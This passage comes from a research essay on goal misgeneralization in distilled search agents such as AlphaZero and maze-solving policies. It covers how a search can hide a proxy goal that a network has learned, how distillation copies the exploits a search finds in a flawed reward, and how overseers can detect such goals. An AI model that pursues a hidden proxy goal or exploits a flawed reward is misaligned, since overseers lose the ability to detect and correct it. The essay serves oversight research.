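The figures for training with the module come from the version that allowed only forcing moves whenever one was available. The network learned about as much from a version that made forcing moves more likely without requiring them.

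A small part of the habit clearly passed into the network. In Gomoku, the full system answered threats 86.2 percentage points more often than the ordinary program with the module off, but only 12.6 points of that advantage remained when the researchers removed the module. This shows that a network can absorb a preference from its teacher's search, but not that it can absorb a goal, because answering threats is a tactical habit that also helps to win. Every test also kept a search of 32 simulations, so the experiment did not test the network without lookahead.

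A test of the full Gomoku system would have shown perfect defence, with no warning of how the program would play without the module. Likewise, a search with the right reward could override a network that had learned a proxy, so that the system behaved well in every test. If the search were then switched off, the proxy already in the network would guide the system's behaviour. Search masked AlphaZero's value errors in tic-tac-toe in much the same way. An overseer who watched only behaviour could wrongly conclude that distillation had created the goal, when the search had been hiding it. Overseers can avoid this mistake by testing the version that will be deployed, with the search budget it will have in use.

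### Weak play and wrong goals

Many distilled systems fail in new situations because they lack skill, not because they pursue the wrong goal. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) found that AlphaZero performed considerably worse, even in tic-tac-toe, when it sampled moves from its policy without search. In *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe* (2018), a network trained by passively watching a demonstrator succeeded in 11% of new passing tasks and 12% of new construction tasks, and it always failed at maze navigation and sorting. Networks like these are unlikely to pursue any goal competently in an unfamiliar setting.

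More varied experience makes a network more capable. In the same 2018 study, a learner that probed the demonstrator to bring out new behaviour succeeded in 36% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. But varied experience is also the first condition Langosco and colleagues list for goal misgeneralization. An agent trained on many maze layouts learns to find its way anywhere, and if the cheese was always in the corner during training, the agent can use that skill to reach the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. Varied experience protects against this only if it includes cases where the proxy fails, such as mazes with the cheese outside the corner.

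Some agents without search clearly have the skill to pursue a misgeneralized goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their agents on both the intended goal and a proxy goal that they had never used in training. The results suggested that agents that failed at the intended task could still pursue the proxy capably. In their version of keys and chests, levels that distinguished the two goals had at most three chests within reach, so an agent that carried more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake.

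These agents show that searchless networks can meet the fourth premise, but they learned without a search to copy, so they don't show that distilled networks usually meet it. Strong distilled networks probably can meet it in familiar games, given how well Leela's policy plays. They are less likely to meet it where their skill collapses, as the chess transformer's did on boards with up to 15 knights.

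A less competent system with the wrong goal is less dangerous, but its goal can be harder to diagnose. Langosco and colleagues point out that a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incapable agent causes only accidents. But an overseer who expects a searchless system to make mistakes may attribute a failure caused by a proxy goal to weak play. If search makes ordinary mistakes rare, failures caused by the wrong goal are easier to notice. Amortization may therefore hide a wrong goal more by adding ordinary mistakes than by removing the search tree.

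### Tests that separate the two goals

The fifth premise is close to true by definition. If two goals call for the same action in every training situation, an overseer can't tell them apart with any number of tests drawn from those situations. Keeping a search that relies on learned values would not change this.

Overseers can design other tests. An auditor who suspects that an agent goes to the corner rather than the cheese can move the cheese. If half of the redesigned levels would reveal the proxy, five in a row would miss it only 3% of the time, whereas it might take thousands of random checks on deployment data to find it. The scoring method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues then shows whether the agent is simply failing or is succeeding at something else. Both steps require someone to guess the proxy, which is harder in more complex tasks. A maze with one piece of cheese has few things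 to move, but a program that manages a warehouse or a power grid could have learned any of thousands of regularities.

Researchers can use interpretability to form and test guesses about an agent's goal. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examined the maze agent that Mini and colleagues had studied, and found that many channels in its last convolutional layer have clear meanings, such as "go up" or "go left". When the cheese was in the top right 5×5 squares, following these channels led to it. When the cheese was elsewhere, they often pointed to the top right corner instead. The agent does no search, yet its activations contain direct evidence of the wrong goal, which counts against the claim that amortization hides such a goal permanently.

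The researchers in this case already knew that the agent went to the corner and where the cheese was. Finding an unknown goal in a large network is much harder. An overseer might also read the wrong part of the network. The CoinRun actor and critic had different proxies, so an overseer who studied the value function would have misidentified what drove the agent's behaviour. A search tree has the same weakness as evidence about a policy, because its scores come mainly from the value function. In Leela, the final layers can override a solution that earlier layers found.

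### Millidge's case for amortized systems

Some researchers think replacing search with learned behaviour makes a system safer. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post written at the AI company Conjecture, Beren Millidge argues that a direct optimizer with enough computation can behave arbitrarily differently from how it behaved before, because it can search for ways to exploit any flaw in its reward function. By contrast, an amortized system's behaviour should stay close to the solutions in its training data.

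Millidge argues that more computation helps an amortized system fit its data more exactly, which should make it safer if the data make harmful actions very unlikely. The remaining risk is misgeneralization, where the network gives a harmful action a higher probability than the data justify. Millidge expects this risk to shrink predictably as networks grow, so developers could in theory characterize a system's behaviour in new situations before deploying it. Sudden jumps in ability should also be rarer, and developers can shape the system through its dataset as well as its reward. However, Millidge expects advanced systems to combine both kinds of optimization, but says this forecast is highly uncertain.

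Ngo and colleagues described a planner with a biased reward model, and that example supports part of this case. If the search and the network share the same wrong values, switching off the search probably makes the system less effective at pursuing them. An overseer could no longer inspect the search tree, but the system might also do less damage before anyone noticed.

Readers of the post objected. One argued that almost any system can be described as modelling a distribution, so the description does not make a system harmless. On this view, asking for better data only restates the problem. A dataset showing exactly how a superintelligent system should behave would be enough to train one safely, but nobody has such a dataset.

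Another reader objected that in reinforcement learning, developers usually spend extra computation on more experience, which, with enough exploration, will include the unwanted solutions that a direct optimizer would have found. The amortized agent then learns those solutions, and removing them from the data may be as hard as restricting the search. The objection is especially strong for distillation, where a search produces the training targets. If the search has found a way to exploit a flawed reward, the network learns to copy the exploit.

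One reader also questioned Millidge's claim about predictability, agreeing that misgeneralization should decrease with scale but doubting that anyone could forecast by how much. Researchers can measure how performance improves on data like the training data, but they have no complete list of the unfamiliar situations a system might meet, so they can't measure improvement there in the same way.

Others argued that the distinction might not last, because networks could learn to search internally and developers can build a planner around an amortized model. Millidge had acknowledged the first possibility but thought a fixed number of layers made a powerful internal search difficult. One reader answered that nobody knows enough about feed-forward networks to be confident of that. The look-ahead in Leela and the planning in Sokoban agents have since strengthened the objection, although neither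 is a powerful general search.

Staying close to trained behaviour also offers less protection than it seems to. The CoinRun agent failed by repeating its trained behaviour when that behaviour no longer served the goal. Millidge's argument is a good reason to expect fewer novel and extreme actions from an amortized system, but it has little bearing on whether overseers will notice a familiar action that has become the wrong one, which may attract less attention than a strange one.

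### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have taken an agent with a misgeneralized goal and varied how much it searches at deployment. In the closest studies, Li and colleagues switched a feature of the search on and off, but they studied a habit rather than a misgeneralized goal. Langosco and colleagues studied wrong goals in agents that never searched. Hamrick and colleagues varied the search and tested agents in new mazes, but the agents had no proxy goal. In their study, search with the real simulator helped most when an agent had trained on only a few mazes, which suggests that accurate search can compensate for some unfamiliarity.

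Researchers could test this directly in the maze where the cheese is always in the corner during training. They would train one group of agents by distilling a search and another without search, then move the cheese and run the distilled agents with, say, 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 simulations per move. They would run the search once with the true reward for cheese and once with only the learned values. Based on the mathematics of lookahead, a deep enough search with the true reward should go to the cheese, while a search with the learned values should reach the corner more reliably. Comparing the two groups with search turned off would show whether distillation makes agents more or less likely to learn the proxy goal.

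That would measure only what the agents do. To answer the second question, the researchers would test what overseers notice by giving the same agent to several groups who did not know about the corner. One group would receive the search trees from every decision, another could rerun the search on a sample of decisions, and a third would have only the network. The number of levels each group needed to identify the wrong goal would directly measure the delay. If the third group never identified it, even with interpretability tools, that would be evidence that amortization hides the goal.

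A similar comparison is possible with language models. A developer can run a simple search at deployment by generating many answers and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest, or can use reinforcement learning to train the model to produce high-scoring answers directly. One person who replied to Millidge pointed out that, in earlier work, the two methods' results changed differently when optimization against an imperfect reward model went too far. They also proposed testing how each method behaves when the reward model itself generalizes badly.
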